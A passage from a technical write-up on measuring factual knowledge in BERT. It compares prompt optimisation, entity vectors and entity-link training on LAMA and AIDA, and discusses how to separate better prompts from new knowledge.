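| OptiPrompt on Zhong and colleagues' hard facts | 24.3% to 33.0% | clearer prompts, and perhaps stored facts that handwritten ones miss |
| Entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec on LAMA-UHN | 20.2% to 31.1% | new knowledge |
| Training BERT itself on Wikipedia's links, AIDA stories | F1 of 67.8 to 79.3 | new knowledge about which entity a name refers to |

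The effects of better thresholds and better prompts are hard to separate, because changing a prompt's wording changes both what the question means and which answers it favours. Zhao and colleagues raised BERT-base's accuracy by 31 points by choosing the best prompt for each relation. The weights stayed the same, so the gain can't be new knowledge. Some of it comes from clearer wording and some from prompts that happen to favour common answers, but the accuracy figures alone can't show how much comes from each.

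The frozen entity classifier is missing from the table because no existing comparison isolates what it gains over BERT's own output. BERT's output layer can't output entities, but E-BERT's converted vectors let BERT rank candidate entities. Ranking the same candidates for the same AIDA mentions as the frozen classifier would be the closest equivalent to comparing a probe with the YES-NO score difference. Because the converted vectors contain knowledge from Wikipedia2Vec, the test would also need a control with the vectors shuffled among the candidates.
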